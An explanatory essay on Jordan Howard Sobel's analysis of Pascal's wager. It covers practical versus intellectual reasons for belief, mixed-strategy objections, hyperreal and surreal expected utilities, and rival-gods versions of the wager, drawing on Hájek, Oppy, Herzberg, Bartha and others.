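# Sobel on Pascalian wagers: infinite values, rival gods and expected value

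## Pascal's wager as a decision problem, and Sobel's question

Pascal's wager is the argument that a person should believe in God because believing is the better bet. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal sketched it in the notes that became his *Pensées* (1670). He thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, and the wager is not meant to show that God does.

In *Pascalian Wagers*, Jordan Howard Sobel asks what someone should do if they are convinced that there are no good arguments for or against God, and their evidence and experience do not favor either side, so they cannot decide the matter on intellectual grounds. He answers that such a person can have good practical reasons for believing in God. Whether they do depends on how probable they think the consequences of believing are and how much they value them, and people differ on both.

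Sobel (1929–2010) taught at the University of Toronto from 1969 until he retired in 1995. Much of his reputation rests on causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about. In *In memoriam*, Wlodek Rabinowicz (2010) put Sobel's version of the theory on a par with the classic ones by David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. "Pascalian Wagers" appeared in the journal *Synthese* in 1996. Sobel revised and somewhat expanded it as the thirteenth and last chapter of his book *Logic and Theism* (2004).

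### The matrix

Decision theorists set out a choice as a table. Each row is an option and each column is a way the world might be. Each cell holds a number for how good that outcome is to the person choosing, which they call its value or its utility (the two words mean the same here). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the standard table:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
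|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The ∞ stands for salvation, whose value is greater than every finite value. The other three entries can be any finite numbers. If God does not exist, f₁ is the value of a religious life and f₃ is the value of an irreligious one. f₂ is the value of wagering against God if God exists. Readers of Pascal disagree about f₂. Michael Martin, a philosopher critical of theism, sets it at minus infinity, while Sobel keeps it finite in his 1996 article. Sobel has some support from Pascal, who writes that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect.

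Pascal ran several arguments together in one short fragment, and the simplest of them uses no probabilities. One option *dominates* another when it is at least as good in every case and better in some case. "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing," Pascal writes. If someone who wagers for God loses nothing when there is no God, then f₁ equals f₃. The options then tie when there is no God, and wagering for God is better when there is one, so wagering for God dominates, whatever the size of the prize. The argument still has a gap, because a person who gives God's existence a probability of zero has no reason to care about the left-hand column, and for that person the two options are equally good.

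The bigger problem is that belief usually requires some sacrifice. A religious life takes time and rules out some pleasures, and Pascal concedes that the practices he recommends "will deaden your acuteness". Suppose someone puts f₃ at 0 and f₁ at −10. Wagering for God is then better if God exists and worse if he does not, so neither option dominates. Pascal anticipates this objection by having his imagined opponent reply, "I may perhaps wager too much."

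At the end of the fragment, Pascal argues that the believer will be faithful, humble, grateful and generous, and will "gain in this life" rather than lose by believing. If so, f₁ is higher than f₃, and the dominance argument returns in a stronger form, because the worst result of wagering for God is better than the best result of wagering against. But this will be true only of some people, since one person may flourish in a parish where another is bored and resentful. So even before we assign any probabilities, the dominance argument depends on whose values go into the table.

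Where neither option dominates, probabilities have to come in. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability, and the usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Pascal warms up with even odds. If you stake one life on a fair coin and could win three, the bet is worth one and a half lives to you, and you would be foolish to refuse it. The historian of probability Ian Hacking called the assumption that God's existence is an even bet "a monstrous premiss". Pascal can do without it, though. Let *p* be whatever probability the person gives to God's existence. Then:

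Expected value of wagering for God = *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × f₁ = ∞

Expected value of wagering against God = *p* × f₂ + (1 − *p*) × f₃, which is finite

It helps to see what the infinite prize is doing here. Put a finite reward R in its place. Wagering for God then has the higher expected value only if

R > f₂ + ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (f₃ − f₁)

With the illustrative cost still at 10 and f₂ set at 0, the reward has to exceed 990 if the probability is one in a hundred, and 9,999,990 if it is one in a million. The reward needed grows without limit as the probability shrinks, so a doubter can reject any finite offer by assigning a low enough probability. If the reward is infinite, any positive probability seems to be enough to justify wagering, however large the finite cost.

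Only a probability of exactly zero makes a clear difference. On the usual convention that ∞ × 0 = 0, the comparison shrinks to f₁ against f₃, and a strict atheist who finds religion costly should stay away. (The rule that a positive fraction of ∞ is still ∞ also makes trouble for the argument, because it gives a slim chance of salvation the same expected value as a certainty of it.)

### Reasons to believe and reasons to think it true

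The calculation contains no evidence about God, since it takes the probability *p* as given and leaves it unchanged. Any reason it gives for believing is therefore of an unusual kind. Sobel spends the first part of the chapter distinguishing *intellectual* reasons for a belief, which bear on whether it is true, from *practical* reasons, which concern what follows from holding it. Graham Oppy, an atheist philosopher of religion, draws much the same distinction in *Pascal's Wager Is a Possible Bet (But Not a Very Good One)*, a reply to Harmon Holcomb. He says that considerations of truth, evidence and explanatory power guide theoretical reason, while the consequences of actions guide practical reason.

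In an example that is not Sobel's, someone offers a fortune to anyone who sincerely believes that the number of stars is even. The offer is no evidence that the number is even, but it gives people a strong practical reason to acquire the belief, for instance through hypnosis.

Oppy's review article, also titled *Logic and Theism*, reports Sobel's own example of trusting a lover. Whether one's lover is trustworthy is an intellectual question, and whether to trust one's lover is a practical one. Sobel thinks a person may permissibly answer the two questions with any combination of "yes" and "no". Someone who does not know whether the lover is trustworthy may still decide to trust or not to trust, and someone who does know may find that it makes no practical difference. Sobel writes that "there are no restrictions" on how the two sorts of reason can combine, and he takes belief in God to be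 similar.

Oppy doubts the similarity. He grants that it could be reasonable to trust someone whom one judges untrustworthy, but he does not think that a person who judges that God does not exist could conclude in the same way that they ought to believe that he does. In his view, practical reasons can bear on whether to trust a lover, but only intellectual reasons can bear on whether one ought to believe that God exists.

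The analogy between trust and belief depends a good deal on what "trust" means. Trusting is largely a matter of action, such as lending the savings or not checking the phone, and a person can do these things despite private doubts. Believing that God exists is taking a proposition to be true, and someone who judges it false already takes the opposite to be true. So the analogy is weakest in the case where Oppy presses it, that of a person who answers "no, God does not exist" and "yes, I should believe that he does". It holds up much better for a person who answers "I don't know" to the intellectual question, which is the case Sobel starts from.

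Sobel can also answer by pointing to actions. In the preface to *Logic and Theism*, he describes the chapter as a study of practical arguments for *cultivating* belief, which take account of the consequences of believing and of the steps people take to acquire the belief. Practical reasons plainly apply to taking such steps. Oppy accepts this in his reply to Holcomb, where he reads the wager as advice to take actions that have some chance of leading to belief.

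This saves much of Sobel's position, though probably not all of it. Sobel holds that "states and options" are pragmatically reasonable only if they maximize subjective expected value (expected value by the person's own probabilities and values). Since a belief is a state, he means to assess believing by its consequences, as well as the churchgoing that leads up to it. Oppy rejects assessing the belief this way. If Oppy is right, it can still be reasonable to set out to become a believer, but the calculation doesn't make the resulting belief reasonable. Pascal could accept this, since his aim was to get people to set out.

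The two sorts of reason are not wholly separate, either. The calculation requires a value of *p*, and, as Oppy points out in his reply to Holcomb, probabilities are a matter for theoretical reason. Taken literally, Pascal's statement that "Reason can decide nothing here" would leave no probability to use, and picking one because the result is pleasant would be wishful thinking. The argument works only on a milder reading, on which the evidence is too weak to settle the question but good enough to support a probability. Sobel's opening question fits this reading, since his undecided person's evidence does not *sufficiently* support either side.

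### What the wagerer actually chooses

One objection to the top row of the table is that nobody can believe something just by deciding to. Pascal's imagined opponent raises it himself ("I am so made that I cannot believe"). Pascal advises him to copy people who once had the same difficulty, to take holy water and have masses said, and to act as if he believed until the passions that stand in the way weaken. Shaffer (2017), in *A Thoroughly Modern Wager*, reads Pascal as granting that belief is not under direct voluntary control and therefore recommending indirect means. Paul Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, defines wagering for God accordingly, as taking steps that one hopes will lead to full belief.

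For Pascal, wagering for God therefore means taking up a set of practices and keeping them up until death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he does not imagine an infinite reward for someone who wagers for God only for a moment, or only one day a month. The choice at any given moment is whether to start these practices, and not starting counts as wagering against God.

This answers the complaint about believing at will, but it adds an uncertainty that the two-by-two table leaves out, since the practices might not work. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is 1,000, the probability of God's existence is 0.1, and the chance that a course of masses produces real belief is 0.2. If only real belief earns the reward, its expected value for someone starting the practices is 20, rather than the 100 given by the table. A follower of Pascal may reply that God would reward sincere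 effort whether or not it succeeded. That may be so, but it is a further assumption about God, and different people will give it different probabilities.

A similar question is whether God would reward a belief that began as a bet. Sobel treats this worry in a separate wager. Oppy, a critic of Pascal's argument, thinks the objection fails in its usual form, because the selfish motive only has to start a person toward faith and can disappear long before they reach a faith that deserves a reward.

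### Whether Sobel refutes the wager

Sobel's chapter on wagers is more favourable to religious belief than the rest of *Logic and Theism*, which is a long and mostly hostile examination of theism. In *Sobel's Acid Bath for Theism*, the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig calls the book's verdict "almost uniformly negative", but he lists this chapter among the exceptions because Sobel argues in it that at least some wagers in favour of belief are viable. Robert Koons, in his review of the book, calls the chapter's treatment of wagers "brilliant and fair-minded".

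Sobel holds that belief in God can have good practical support for someone who is "convinced that he does not have good intellectual reasons" for it. He leaves out of the chapter the "anti-Pascalian" arguments, which would offer practical reasons for avoiding theistic belief or getting rid of it. But he rejects the idea that one wager binds everybody. Oppy quotes his conclusion that the right belief for people depends on "their credences and preferences, their values and probabilities" (a credence is a degree of belief), and lists nine wagers that suit different patterns of these.

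Oppy adds that, on Sobel's findings, reasonable theists will and should find different wagers compelling, while reasonable atheists will and should find none compelling. But the standard table applies to atheists too. A person who puts God's existence at one in a million and places an infinite value on salvation gets the same expected value, ∞, as a firm believer does. An atheist gets a different answer only by using different probabilities, values or possibilities. In the reply to Holcomb, Oppy suggests that reasonable atheists and agnostics will do so. He thinks they will give God at most an infinitesimal probability (greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number), or take seriously a God who rewards everyone regardless of belief, or think rival gods no less deserving of attention. That may well describe most of them, but it does not describe every doubter. On Sobel's account,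 a doubter whose probabilities and values are of the right sort can have a good practical reason to start going to mass.

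## Infinite values, mixed strategies and hyperreal numbers

Pascal's wager works for any positive probability because a positive fraction of ∞ is still ∞. But the same rule makes wagering for God tie with many other options, some of them not religious. Sobel thought a better number system would break the tie.

### Why a coin toss does as well as wagering

Suppose you toss a fair coin, and wager for God if it lands heads and against God if it lands tails. Decision theorists call this a *mixed strategy*, because a chance event decides which option you take. Its expected value is

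½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite number) = ∞

which is exactly the expected value of wagering for God outright. The odds don't matter either. Alan Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, gives the examples of wagering only if a die lands six, only if your lottery ticket wins next week, and only if you see a meteor quantum-tunnel through a mountain. Each of these plans has an expected value of ∞.

The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey pointed out in 1983 that a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance have the same expected value on this arithmetic. In 1986, Antony Duff argued that whatever you do, you might still come to believe in God, so everything you might do has infinite expected value. Hájek develops Duff's point. If you go for a beer instead of thinking about the wager, there is some chance that you will end up wagering for God anyway, and the same is true if you take up devil worship. Hájek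 supports this with regularity, the principle that a rational person gives a probability of zero only to contradictions. But he does not need the principle, since the argument works as long as you give some chance, for whatever reason, to wagering later.

Hájek concludes that Pascal's argument is invalid. Even if God's existence has a positive probability, the table of values is right and rationality requires the act with the highest expected value, it does not follow that you must wager for God, because the coin toss and the beer have the highest expected value too. Someone might object that Hájek has merely added rows to Pascal's table. He replies that decision theorists normally treat mixed strategies as available whenever the basic options are, and that the argument is unsound on either diagnosis. The problem extends well beyond religion, because if every act has a value of ∞, expected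 value gives no guidance about anything. Hájek takes this to show that ∞ has no place in decision theory when treated this way. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson describe a later extension of the problem, in which a person who is still deliberating, and thinks they might decide for God, already has infinite expected value and so has no reason to stop deliberating.

One natural reply is that if the coin lands tails, you face Pascal's choice again, and his argument still seems to support wagering for God. Hájek answers that a good strategy can turn out badly and, more importantly, that your expected value after tails is still ∞ whatever you do next. The calculation therefore gives you no more reason to wager after the toss than before it. Someone who tossed again after every tails would very probably end up wagering (the chance is 1,023 in 1,024 within ten tosses),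 but tossing again has no higher expected value than going for the beer.

In 1994 George Schlesinger proposed that, where expected values are infinite, we break ties by choosing the option with the highest probability of winning the prize. This rule excludes the coin, the die and the beer, and it is hard to dispute as advice. Hájek objects that Pascal never appeals to such a rule, so adding it produces a different argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* also record Roy Sorensen's objection that the rule is ad hoc. It would be better to derive the rule from a theory of value.

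### Sobel's repair

Sobel's article came out seven years before Hájek's and cites a 1994 draft of it. In the published version, Hájek cites Sobel and applauds his view that decision theorists should remain open to using hyperreal numbers.

Georg Cantor's infinite numbers are not much help. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) explain that his infinite cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, stay the same when added to or multiplied by a smaller nonzero number. His ordinal numbers, which measure positions in a sequence, can give different sums depending on the order of addition. Sobel discusses the problems with Cantorian infinities in the article and the hyperreals in an appendix.

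The *hyperreal numbers*, which Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s, extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic. Let ω be one of the infinite ones. Then ω/2 is smaller than ω, and ω + 1 is larger. As an illustration, set the probability of God's existence at 0.01, the value of salvation at ω and every other payoff at zero:

| Option | Chance of salvation | Value using ∞ | Value using ω |
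|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | 0.01 | ∞ | 0.01ω |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.005 | ∞ | 0.005ω |
| Wager only if one ticket in a million wins | 0.00000001 | ∞ | 0.00000001ω |
| Wager against God, with no chance of a change of mind | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wagering outright now comes first, and it beats the coin toss by 0.005ω, which is itself infinite. The result does not depend on setting the other payoffs to zero. Let *q* be the chance that a mixed strategy leads to wagering, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the finite entries in the standard table. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, calculates the advantage of wagering outright. In the notation used here, it is

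(1 − *q*) × [*p* × (ω − f₂) + (1 − *p*) × (f₁ − f₃)]

The first term inside the square brackets is infinite and the second is finite, so no finite cost of a religious life can change the order. (This assumes that neither *p* nor 1 − *q* is infinitesimal.)

Oppy reports that Sobel saw no reason to keep hyperreal numbers out of decision theory and therefore thought Duff's objection failed on technical grounds. Sobel is right about the ranking, and he reaches Schlesinger's verdict without a separate rule. But Duff is still partly right, because going for a beer has infinite expected value if it leaves an ordinary positive chance of wagering later. Hájek thinks a defender of the wager could accept this as long as the options are ranked correctly, which they are.

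### Probabilities that cancel the reward

Hyperreal numbers also give the doubter a new way to resist the wager. Every infinite number ω has an infinitesimal reciprocal, 1/ω. If a person's probability for God's existence is 1/ω, a reward of ω adds only 1/ω × ω = 1 to the expected value of wagering. Suppose again that a religious life has a value of −10 if God does not exist, and that the other finite values are zero. Wagering then has an expected value of about −9 and not wagering has a value of 0, so this person should not wager.

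An infinitesimal probability lets the doubter avoid the wager's conclusion only if it is small enough relative to the reward. If the reward is ω, a probability of 1/√ω contributes √ω to the expected value, which is still infinite, while a probability of 1/ω² contributes only 1/ω.

Chen and Rubio give an example in which having an infinitesimal probability seems reasonable. A person would accept a free ticket in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets and a $10 prize, but would not pay any amount for it, however small. Her probability of winning is above zero and below every positive real number. Hájek sketches how someone could come to think the same way about God. One can invent infinitely many incompatible hypotheses about which God to wager for, and someone with no reason to favor any of them might spread their probability evenly, leaving an infinitesimal share for each.

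Most doubters probably do not assign God's existence an infinitesimal probability. Someone who puts it at one in a trillion still assigns it an ordinary positive probability, so the infinite prize still gives the wager infinite expected value. Hájek finds it plausible that no one actually assigns God's existence an infinitesimal probability. He also thinks Pascal anticipated the problem, since Pascal limits his claim to cases without infinitely many chances of loss for each chance of gain.

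### Does expected-value theory allow infinite prizes?

In 1994 Edward McClennen raised a different objection, about the reason for maximizing expected value. The usual reason is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences among gambles meet certain conditions, one can assign real numbers to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. One of the conditions is *continuity*. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, there must be some probability at which a gamble between A and C is as good to them as B for sure.

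Hájek and Jackson explain the conflict by imagining a dial that controls the probability of salvation in a gamble that otherwise gives nothing. The gamble is better than a dollar at every positive setting and worse at zero, so no setting makes the two equal. A person who puts infinite value on salvation therefore violates a condition of the theorem that is meant to justify Pascal's rule.

Bartha shows that ∞ breaks other conditions too. Improving one of a gamble's prizes, or raising the chance of its best prize, should make the gamble better, but if the gamble is already worth ∞, its value may not change. Hyperreal values avoid those failures, and only continuity remains a problem. One could deny that rational people must have continuous preferences, as Hájek has done elsewhere. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would then no longer apply, and something would have to replace it.

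Sobel conjectured in 1996 that the theorem has a hyperreal version, and Herzberg proved it in 2011. He considers lotteries over a finite number of basic outcomes, with probabilities that may themselves be hyperreal, and puts four conditions on a person's preferences:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if *z* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *x*, then *z* is at least as good as *x*.
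- *Infinitesimal continuity*: if *z* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *x*, then some mixture of *x* and *z* is worse than *y* and another is better than *y*, where the mixing probabilities may be infinitesimally close to 0 or 1.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.

A further technical condition is that a suitable mathematical formula can define the preferences. Under these conditions, one can assign hyperreal numbers to the outcomes so that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value. Herzberg proves this by applying Robinson's transfer principle to the original theorem. The principle carries suitably stated truths about the real numbers over to the hyperreals.

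Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and ω. A gamble that pays ω with probability *r*, and otherwise 0, is worth *r*ω. This is more than 1 for every positive real *r*, so ordinary continuity fails. Infinitesimal continuity also allows *r* to be a positive infinitesimal, which is smaller than every positive real number. The gamble is then worth ½ at *r* = 1/(2ω), 1 at *r* = 1/ω and 2 at *r* = 2/ω.

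This answers McClennen on behalf of anyone whose preferences meet the conditions. It does not show that people ought to value salvation infinitely, and completeness now asks a great deal of them, because they must be able to rank lotteries with infinitesimal chances. (Herzberg points out that they need not give God's existence an infinitesimal probability themselves.)

Herzberg did not see how to prove a similar theorem for the *surreal numbers*, John Conway's larger system of infinite and infinitesimal numbers. Chen and Rubio did so in 2020, with similar conditions. In one of their examples, two coin tosses both pay an infinite prize on heads, but on tails the first pays nothing and the second pays 10,000. The tosses tie if the prize is valued at ∞. If it is valued at ω, they are worth 0.5ω and 0.5ω + 5,000, so the second ranks higher, as it should. The theory also handles infinite losses.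 A 90% chance of gaining ω with a 10% chance of losing ω is worth 0.8ω, whereas ∞ − ∞ has no defined value.

Chen and Rubio admit that their surreal theory cannot describe someone who would refuse any sum of money for even an infinitesimal reduction in their chance of salvation, because in the theory a small enough reduction always has a finite price.

Herzberg's theorem allows only a finite number of basic outcomes, and Chen and Rubio's only a finite number of possible states of the world, which is enough for Pascal's four-cell table. *Evaluating the Infinite*, published by Forethought, is more ambitious and uses hyperreals to give fine-grained values to infinite sums and integrals. It raises the same objection to the standard approach, that having only one positive infinite value makes all infinitely valuable things equal.

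### Hájek's dilemma

Hájek agrees that the wager can be made valid, and offers four ways to do it. In the first, salvation has the surreal value ω. In the second, every outcome has an earthly value and a heavenly value, and any gain in heavenly value outranks any gain in earthly value, which suits the person Chen and Rubio could not describe. The third uses average value over an endless future, so a finite earthly life has no effect on the average when eternal happiness follows. The fourth makes the prize finite, but large enough to persuade the most skeptical person who will ever live, excluding people who give God's existence a zero or infinitesimal probability. In all four, wagering outright is better than the coin toss.

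Hájek then argues that none of them is faithful to Pascal. Pascal wrote that "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it", which Hájek takes to mean that nothing could be better than salvation. But if salvation is worth ω, something worth ω + 1 would be better. Something worth ω² would be better by the same factor that ω is better than 1, making salvation trivial by comparison. If adding to the value of salvation changes nothing, as with ∞, mixed strategies tie with wagering outright, but if they do not tie, as with ω, salvation falls far short of the best thing conceivable.

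Sylvia Wenmackers has replied that a larger number on the scale need not correspond to any reward. This seems right, since multiplying every value in the table by ω moves salvation from ω to ω² without changing anybody's preferences. Herzberg similarly thinks the choice of ω is no more arbitrary than the choice of units on an ordinary scale of value. He also doubts that salvation is beyond improvement, since a saved person might be happier still if their loved ones were saved.

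The dilemma is mainly a problem for interpreters of Pascal. Sobel asks what a person with given probabilities and values has practical reason to do. Such a person can value salvation at ω without believing that nothing better is conceivable.

Herzberg nevertheless builds a number system of the kind Hájek thought impossible. It contains the real numbers, a greatest value *I* and a fraction *qI* for every probability *q* above zero. Adding a real number to *I* leaves it unchanged, so salvation cannot be improved. But ½*I* is less than *I*, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is still worth less than wagering outright.

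However, Herzberg can justify this system only for a person who is indifferent among the three outcomes other than salvation. For that person, a religious life involves no overall sacrifice and God does not punish unbelievers. This restriction is hard to remove, as Chen and Rubio's two coin tosses show when salvation is the infinite prize. Both are worth ½*I* in Herzberg's system, because the extra 5,000 adds nothing to an infinite value. Someone who cares about the money would prefer the toss that includes it, and independence requires them to. So anyone who insists that salvation plus a dollar is no better than salvation has to ignore some real differences between gambles. Herzberg thinks the plain hyperreal version is probably the most suitable.

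Bartha avoids the problem by not giving salvation a value of its own. He measures how far one outcome lies above a chosen base point relative to how far another does. Outcome A is infinitely valuable relative to B if the person would give up B for any chance of A, however slim, when losing would leave them with the base point. Relative to salvation, salvation itself scores 1 and the other three outcomes in Pascal's table score 0. Wagering outright then scores *p*, a mixed strategy scores *pq*, and wagering against God scores 0.

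Sobel objected to an earlier proposal of this kind by Richard Swinburne, arguing that a scale on which all worldly goods score zero misrepresents how they compare with one another. Bartha replies that measuring against a worldly outcome instead recovers those differences. This works, but it takes more than one table to describe a single person's values. Bartha's answer to Hájek is less complete. His system has no ∞ + 1 to assign to a better reward, but something could still be infinitely valuable relative to salvation, and he rules this out only by assuming that salvation is the best outcome.

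Bartha makes clear that calling salvation infinitely valuable to you means that you already prefer any chance of it to any worldly prize. On this view, Pascal has shown what follows for people who have that preference, but he has not given anyone else a reason to acquire it. This is close to Sobel's own position.

### Whether ω measures anything

Oppy has a more basic complaint about Sobel's method. The real numbers have a standard model, but mathematicians can construct the hyperreals in many ways, none of them canonical. Oppy concludes that hyperreals cannot measure anything real. He says it makes no sense to suppose that he has ω + 2 marbles, or that heaven is worth 2ω + 3 units of value.

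Herzberg notes that mathematicians can explicitly define particular hyperreal systems. This is only a partial answer, because being able to define a system does not make it the right one. The better answer is that values in decision theory represent a person's preferences among gambles rather than counts of things, and many sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. The ranking in the table above holds in every hyperreal system and for every infinite ω, because 0.01ω is always greater than 0.005ω.

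Oppy's complaint is stronger when probabilities are infinitesimal. Whether a doubter with an infinitesimal probability should wager depends on how that probability compares with the prize, and it is hard to see what in a real person's attitudes would determine whether it is 1/ω or 1/√ω.

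## Sobel's nine wagers, including rival gods

Some of the nine wagers that Oppy lists change only how good or bad the outcomes are, and others change whom God rewards. The numerical examples below are illustrations and do not come from Sobel.

### Wagers that change only the payoffs

One wager is for people who expect belief to make this life better, as Pascal said it would. Belief then dominates, and it is the better option even for someone who gives God's existence a probability of zero.

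Whether belief benefits the believer is partly an empirical question. Augustine's *Theism Wager* collects summaries of a 2008 debate about it between the philosophers Jeffrey Jordan and John Schellenberg. Jordan argues from social science that believing in God is probably better for a person's happiness and lifespan. Schellenberg replies that the benefits come from community and a hopeful view of the cosmos, which all religions offer. He adds that people who know the evidence is evenly balanced can believe only by deceiving themselves. Jordan answers that self-deception means getting yourself to believe something you take to be false, which these people are not doing. Even if Jordan is right about the averages, Sobel's method requires the value of a religious life to the person choosing, which may be well below the average.

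Another wager, Pascal's simplest case, has rewards only in the next life and no loss in this one. Belief then dominates for anyone who gives God some positive probability. In the wager where belief brings a finite loss, the choice depends on expected value, and a reward of ω favors belief at any ordinary positive probability.

Sobel also considers a wager in which all goods and evils are commensurable. If this means that some amount of earthly good would be as valuable as salvation, salvation has a finite value, and a doubter who thinks God's existence improbable enough can again reject the wager. Jordan (1998), in *Pascal’s wager revisited*, advises Pascal's defenders to accept a finite reward, because infinite value is incompatible with the standard axioms of decision theory.

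### Whom God rewards

A person may believe that there is at most one God and still be unsure whom he would save. Suppose there is a 6% chance of a God who saves everyone and a 4% chance of a God who saves only believers. Believing is worth 0.1ω and not believing is worth 0.06ω, so expected value favors belief. The God who saves everyone adds the same amount to both options, so he doesn't affect the choice. If someone is sure that any God would save everyone, the infinite terms cancel, leaving only the earthly costs and benefits.

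Rival gods are a bigger problem for the wager. Denis Diderot dismissed it in the eighteenth century by remarking that an imam could reason just as well this way. But Duncan points out in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that adding a god who saves only Muslims does not help the atheist, whose expected value is still finite. Adding a god who saves everyone helps only a little, because the atheist is then saved in one case and each kind of believer in two. The atheist does better to propose a god who saves only doubters. Duncan finds this reply in J. L. Mackie, Michael Martin and Oppy, and Jordan traces it to Leslie Stephen in 1898.

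Suppose there is a 2% chance that god A exists and a 1% chance that god B exists, and each rewards only its own believers. There is a 3% chance that god C exists, who rewards only honest doubters, and a 94% chance that no god exists. Every payoff other than salvation is zero.

| Option | Value using ∞ | Value if every reward is ω | Value if B offers ω² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe in A | ∞ | 0.02ω | 0.02ω |
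| Believe in B | ∞ | 0.01ω | 0.01ω² |
| Remain an honest doubter | ∞ | 0.03ω | 0.03ω |

(The doubter does not have to believe in C, only to give C some probability.)

With ∞ the three options tie, and would still tie if C's probability were one in a trillion. Duncan calls an objection that relies on this tie the ambitious many-gods objection, and thinks it fails. Any rule that prefers a likelier infinite prize to a less likely one, such as Schlesinger's, also ranks gods by their probability. The ambitious objection therefore relies on the same faulty arithmetic that makes a coin toss as good as wagering.

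With equal rewards of ω, the best option is the one that the most probable god rewards, which here is doubt. The bare possibility of C is no longer enough to justify doubt, because if C's probability fell to 1.5%, believing in A would be the best option. So the many-gods objection still applies after the arithmetic is repaired, but it becomes an argument about which god is most probable.

Duncan thinks this weaker version is enough to defeat the wager. He allows that scripture may provide very weak evidence for a god who saves only Christians. But he argues that it would be unjust to give people too little evidence and then save only those who believed anyway. Saving only those who respected the lack of evidence would also be unjust, but less so, which makes a god like C somewhat more plausible. He thinks both gods are so improbable that nobody can tell which is more likely, and concludes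 that the wager does not settle what to do.

That is a reasonable position for someone who shares Duncan's view of scripture. A person who finds the New Testament's testimony a little more credible will get a different answer, and on Sobel's approach may act on it. If the two probabilities are equal, the infinite terms cancel and the choice depends on earthly values. If the person cannot compare the probabilities at all, expected value cannot be used to choose.

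### Keeping invented gods out

Defenders of the wager have looked for ways to exclude gods that philosophers made up. Jordan argues that we may ignore any god without a living religious tradition behind it, much as we ignore the chance that a tossed coin will land on its edge. He says that generations of inquirers have examined the traditional gods, while nobody has examined the invented ones.

Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, also defends the wager but rejects this argument. Many false beliefs were traditional for centuries, including the belief that demons spread disease, and atheists are unlikely to accept tradition as a way to filter out rival gods. Pasternack prefers formal requirements that both sides could accept. One is that everyone who makes the same choice must get the same result if the god in question exists. This excludes tricksters such as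 the Norse god Loki, who might save one devotee and reject another on a whim.

The requirement does not exclude C, who treats all honest doubters alike. It may not exclude Loki either, since a trickster who saves a random half of his devotees offers each of them 0.5ω. When the rewards are equal, though, there is little need to exclude any god. Pasternack's god, who insists on purple slippers indoors, can stay in the table with a probability of one in a trillion and will lose to A, B and C.

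The problem arises when the rewards differ. In the last column of the table, wagering on B has the highest expected value even though B is the least probable god. This would still be true if B's probability were one in a trillion, because a trillionth of ω² is greater than 0.03ω. A person who takes every imaginable reward seriously will have to follow whichever invented god promises the most.

Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal’s Wager*, avoid rewards like ω² by assuming that a finite being can live forever but cannot experience infinite happiness at any one moment. They give each afterlife a finite value per year and compare the totals as the number of years grows. This stops B from offering ω², but B could still offer a trillion times as much happiness per year as the others. B would then beat rivals that are nearly a trillion times more probable. Jackson and Rogers recognize that,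 without a limit on how much happiness a person can have in a given time, one extravagant worldview could beat all the others.

Jackson and Rogers allow that atheism is sometimes the better bet. They discuss a possibility raised by Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober, in which unknown laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure and theists eternal pain. They think people who find this likely enough should remain atheists, but they expect most people to find some other infinite afterlife more probable.

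Oppy's *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* objects to this line of reply. Without ∞, the result depends on the exact probabilities and values one uses, and nothing makes one assignment better than another. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single argument that works on every doubter, but much less of one for Sobel, who thinks the answer *should* vary with a person's probabilities and values.

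Oppy also examines a reply by Paul Bartha, who proposes that people keep adjusting their probabilities in favor of the gods that are better to wager on until the probabilities stabilize. Suppose someone starts with even odds between a jealous god, who saves only its own followers, and a generous god, who saves everyone. Following the jealous god brings salvation either way, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 6/7, and eventually approaches 1. This eliminates the generous god, but only by treating the usefulness of a belief as a reason to think it true, which Sobel's distinction between practical and intellectual reasons rules out.

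### Punishment and disapproval

Sobel has a further wager for people who take different policies of punishment seriously. If each god in the table sends everyone it does not reward to hell, every option has some chance of ∞ and some chance of −∞, so the expected values are undefined. With hyperreal values, the options can be compared. Suppose that all three gods offer a reward worth ω, and that B punishes everyone except its own believers with an outcome worth −3ω. Believing in B is worth 0.01ω, doubting is worth 0.03ω − 0.03ω = 0, and believing in A is worth 0.02ω − 0.03ω = −0.01ω. Believing in B has the highest expected value, even though B is the least probable god, because its punishment is so severe.

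Jackson and Rogers get a similar result from their own method. They imagine a man, Peter, choosing among eight simplified worldviews, who thinks atheism 50% likely. Over the first hundred years, atheism is the best choice. After 10,000 years, a view based loosely on Plato and a version of Buddhism tie for best, since their afterlives last at least that long. In the long run, Islam is best. Peter gives it a probability of 3%, the same as Hinduism and Mormonism, but in this example its punishments are twice as harsh.

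It seems wrong that a god should gain followers by being crueler. A person can resist this by assigning crueler gods lower probabilities. Duncan does this by arguing that a perfect being could not torment people forever for innocent beliefs. But the probability has to fall quickly enough to offset the harsher punishment.

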